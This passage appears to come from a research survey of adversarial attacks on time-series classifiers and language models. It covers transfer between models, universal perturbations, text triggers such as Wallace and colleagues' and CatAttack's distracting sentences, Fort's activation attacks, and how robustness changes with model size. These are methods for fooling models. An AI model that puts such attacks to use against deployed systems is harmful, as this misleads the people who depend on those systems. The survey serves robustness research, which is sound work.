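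This is a fairly easy test because the two networks learned from the same training series, use filters of the same three lengths, and both average their features over time before choosing a class. Transfer can also occur between less similar designs. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (2020) tested models that predict a number instead of a class. On stock-price data, BIM examples made for a convolutional network raised the error by 23.4% in a GRU, a recurrent network that reads the series one step at a time.

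Oregi trained four classifiers with the same technique, 1-NN DTW, each on its own 60 series. The table gives the average success rates, with the range in brackets.

| Attack | Classifier attacked | Classifiers with other training data |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 90% | 70% (63–78%) |
| 25 gradient steps | 99% | 68% (60–78%) |
| Genetic search | 100% | 31% (22–36%) |

The attack that always succeeded against its own target transferred least. Attacking 1-NN DTW through a neural network also involves transfer, in this case between two different techniques. Harford and colleagues found that such attacks succeeded between 9% and 19% of the time, though their experiments used other datasets and placed no comparable limit on the changes.

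DTW-AR, the attack that follows a random alignment path, has the highest transfer rates. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* reports that, in networks the attacker never queried, DTW-AR's examples produced the chosen wrong label 65% to 98% of the time for LSTMs and 73% to 95% for transformers, across five datasets. Adversarial training of the target network with PGD lowered the average rate from 88% to 80% for LSTMs and from 83% to 76% for transformers.

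These results seem to contradict the finding that targeted image examples don't transfer between designs, but DTW-AR had no stated limit on the size of its changes. On AtrialFibrillation, which has three classes, the LSTM and the transformer correctly classified only 26% and 22% of the unaltered series, which is worse than random guessing. Yet they gave the attacker's chosen label to 97% and 95% of the altered series. This suggests that the changes were large, because the altered series apparently contained much clearer signs of the target class than real recordings do.

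### Does fitting one model too closely explain the differences?

Oregi attributes the poor transfer of the genetic search to overfitting, meaning that the search exploited details of one classifier's training series. That is plausible, but the attacks also differed in strength. Oregi took the series from the genetic search's results whose probability for the correct class was just under 1/6, while the gradient attacks used the full L2 distance they were allowed, 4.0.

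A probability of 1/6 can leave a narrow margin. Suppose two training series dominate the vote, one from the correct class and one from a wrong class. The wrong class then has five times the weight. Each weight is the exponential of minus the squared distance, which is the sum of squared differences along the best alignment. The squared distance to the wrong class's series is therefore smaller by

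ln 5 ≈ 1.6

A second classifier with a different training set has different nearest neighbours, and changing the gap between the two squared distances by 1.6 is enough to restore the correct label. The attack could therefore fail on that classifier even if it had moved the series towards the wrong label for both classifiers.

DTW-AR deliberately builds in this margin by altering the input until the target class leads by five points. Its developers found that, on heartbeat data, the required lead affected how well the examples fooled an unseen network. A fair test of Oregi's explanation would compare the genetic and gradient attacks at the same distance from the original, or with the same margin.

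Transfer can also be high because a large change really has moved a series into another class, in which case every good classifier should change its answer. Nobody checked the labels of Oregi's altered series, so some of the 60% to 78% may not be errors.

Overfitting is therefore a good explanation for AddAny, where attacking an ensemble helped, and perhaps for the part of BIM's effect that didn't transfer. It explains little about AddSent, whose sentences work mainly because the systems all tend to match keywords.

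The kind of change matters too: on online handwriting, the timing edits of Tamura and colleagues transferred much better than BIM's changes.

### One change for many inputs

An attacker can also look for a single change that works on many inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found such a change for each of several ImageNet networks. Each was a faint pattern that changed the network's answer on most photographs. When each colour value could change by at most 10/255, the pattern made for VGG-19 changed 77.8% of that network's answers and at least 53% of the answers of five other networks.

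Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found the equivalent for text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. A trigger is a short string of words that the attacker adds to every input. On SNLI, triggers reduced accuracy from 89.9% to 0.55% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. On SQuAD, one trigger made a reading system give the attacker's chosen answer to 72% of "why" questions. The triggers transferred to other models on every task tested.

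The SNLI figure needs some caution because one effective trigger was the word "nobody", placed before the second sentence. Adding it can nearly reverse the sentence's meaning, so the classifier may be right to change its answer. The SQuAD trigger is more like AddSent because it contains the false answer along with words that make the model more likely to choose it.

CatAttack's distracting sentences are also universal. Rajeev and colleagues found them by attacking DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, and then added them to problems for the reasoning model R1. This is weak evidence of transfer, because repeated chances to make a mistake could explain much of the reported rise in R1's errors.

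For time series, Rathore, Basak and colleagues (2020) report in *Untargeted, Targeted and Universal Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Time Series* that a single universal perturbation can fool a network on many series from a UCR dataset, and that the attacker needs only a fraction of the training data to find it. A fixed perturbation suits series that start at the same point, such as food spectra. If events can come early or late, it will line up with different parts of different series.

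A generator avoids this problem by producing a new perturbation for each series. Karim and colleagues trained theirs on half of each test set and found that it also worked on the other half without retraining. Baronov and colleagues trained some generators only to copy perturbations that iterated FGSM had produced, with no further access to the classifier. On strawberry spectra, with 613 training series, the best of these generators nearly matched the original attack, and one design surpassed it on two of three classifiers. They were less reliable on GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements with 50 training series.

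The success of these copies suggests that the perturbations for different series share a pattern, but it isn't evidence that attacks transfer between classifiers. Baronov and colleagues state that their generators remain effective when their design differs from the classifier's, but each generator still learned from attacks on the same classifier it was used against.

### Are longer inputs easier to attack?

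Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that short series were harder to attack. ItalyPowerDemand, a dataset of daily electricity demand, has the shortest series in their collection (24 points) and was the second-hardest dataset for both attacks. In the example they plot, the attacks needed a budget of at least 0.3 instead of the usual 0.1.

The linear classifier from the image example predicts this. With the same average weight of 0.05 and a budget of 8/255, an attacker can move the score by 4.8 with 3,072 inputs, but with 24 inputs only by

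24 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 0.04

However, the comparison assumes that the weights stay the same size, but a classifier with few inputs usually has to rely more on each one. Suppose someone doubles the length of a series by recording every value twice. A classifier can halve each weight and give the same scores. The attacker can then change twice as many inputs, but each change has half the effect, so the total shift in the scores is the same.

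Extra inputs help the attacker if the classifier gives them weight even though they carry little information about the class. Many pixels in a photograph are probably like this. Their contributions mostly cancel in an ordinary image, but an attacker can make them all shift the classifier's output in the same direction.

The time-series results don't isolate the effect of length either. Three of the six hardest datasets are computer-generated, and these three also have fairly short series, of 60 to 128 points. Longer series don't show a consistent pattern. BIM lowered accuracy by 70.2 percentage points on engine noise, with 500 points per series, but by 57 on kitchen appliances, with 720. A better test would shorten the series of one dataset step by step and retrain the network each time.

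For text, the effect of input length depends on the attacker's budget. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every position, so a longer input allows more total change. A limit on the number of edits stays the same however long the text is, and each edit matters less in a longer text. TextFooler had no fixed limit on edits and reduced BERT's accuracy to similar levels on short and long film reviews (11.5% and 13.6%), but it changed about 3 words in the average short review and 13 in the average long one.

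### Does the number of possible inputs explain vulnerability?

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, suggests a more general explanation, which is that models are vulnerable because the attacker controls far more information in the input than the output contains. Fort tested this on language models by changing their activations, the numbers a network computes internally for each token. By controlling the activations of a few tokens, an attacker could dictate the model's next tokens, in some cases up to 1,000. This number grew in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controlled.

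Fort found that an attacker needed to control about 16 to 25 bits of the input for each bit of output, and that ordinary token replacements were about as efficient per bit as changes to activations. This would help to explain why text is harder to attack than images. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives the attacker log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, which is less than Fort found was needed to control one bit of output. A CIFAR-10 image with 17 allowed levels for each colour value gives about 12,600 bits, while specifying one of ten classes takes only 3.3 bits.

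The explanation is incomplete. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks have the same 3,072 inputs and ten classes as undefended ones, yet they reach about 75% robust accuracy under an attack budget that reduces an undefended network to 0%. The explanation also fits ItalyPowerDemand poorly. With 17 levels per reading, 24 readings give the attacker about 98 bits to control a choice between two classes. That is well above Fort's 16 to 25 bits, yet the dataset is hard to attack. Fort's figure comes from language models and may not apply to such a small network, but counting bits also ignores how much each permitted change affects the score.

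### Are larger models harder to fool?

Making an image classifier larger does little by itself to improve its robustness. When Mądry and colleagues made the layers of a CIFAR-10 network ten times wider, accuracy under PGD rose only from 0.8% to 3.5% with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it rose from 43.7% to 45.8%, while clean accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. Later networks reached much higher robust accuracy by combining larger models with far more training data, although Bartoldson and colleagues project that it will level off at about 90%.

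Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern for text in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They trained language models with up to about 12 billion parameters to classify text, for example as spam, and attacked them by adding tokens to the text. Without adversarial training, larger models weren't consistently more robust. During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to improve, but more computation. Fort's results agree with the first finding, since the number of input bits needed per output bit hardly changed across models whose sizes differed by a factor of about 100.

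Howe and colleagues also found that attack success rose steadily as the attacker used more computation. At every model size they studied, extra computation helped the attacker more than it helped a defender who used it for adversarial training. The trend as models grew was more favourable to the defender, so the researchers think much larger models could eventually reverse the advantage.

Comparisons between individual models are less informative about the effect of size. In *LBA*, word-replacement attacks on short film reviews succeeded less often against a GPT-4o model than against BERT. GPT-4o is far larger, but it also differs in design and training.

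The time-series studies mostly compare model designs rather than sizes, and how robust a design looks can depend on the attack. On household power use data, iterated FGSM changed 88.7% of a convolutional network's predictions but only 11.3% of an LSTM's. Baronov and colleagues then attacked the same LSTM with a generator that alters the series in several rounds, which changed 67.4% of the predictions.
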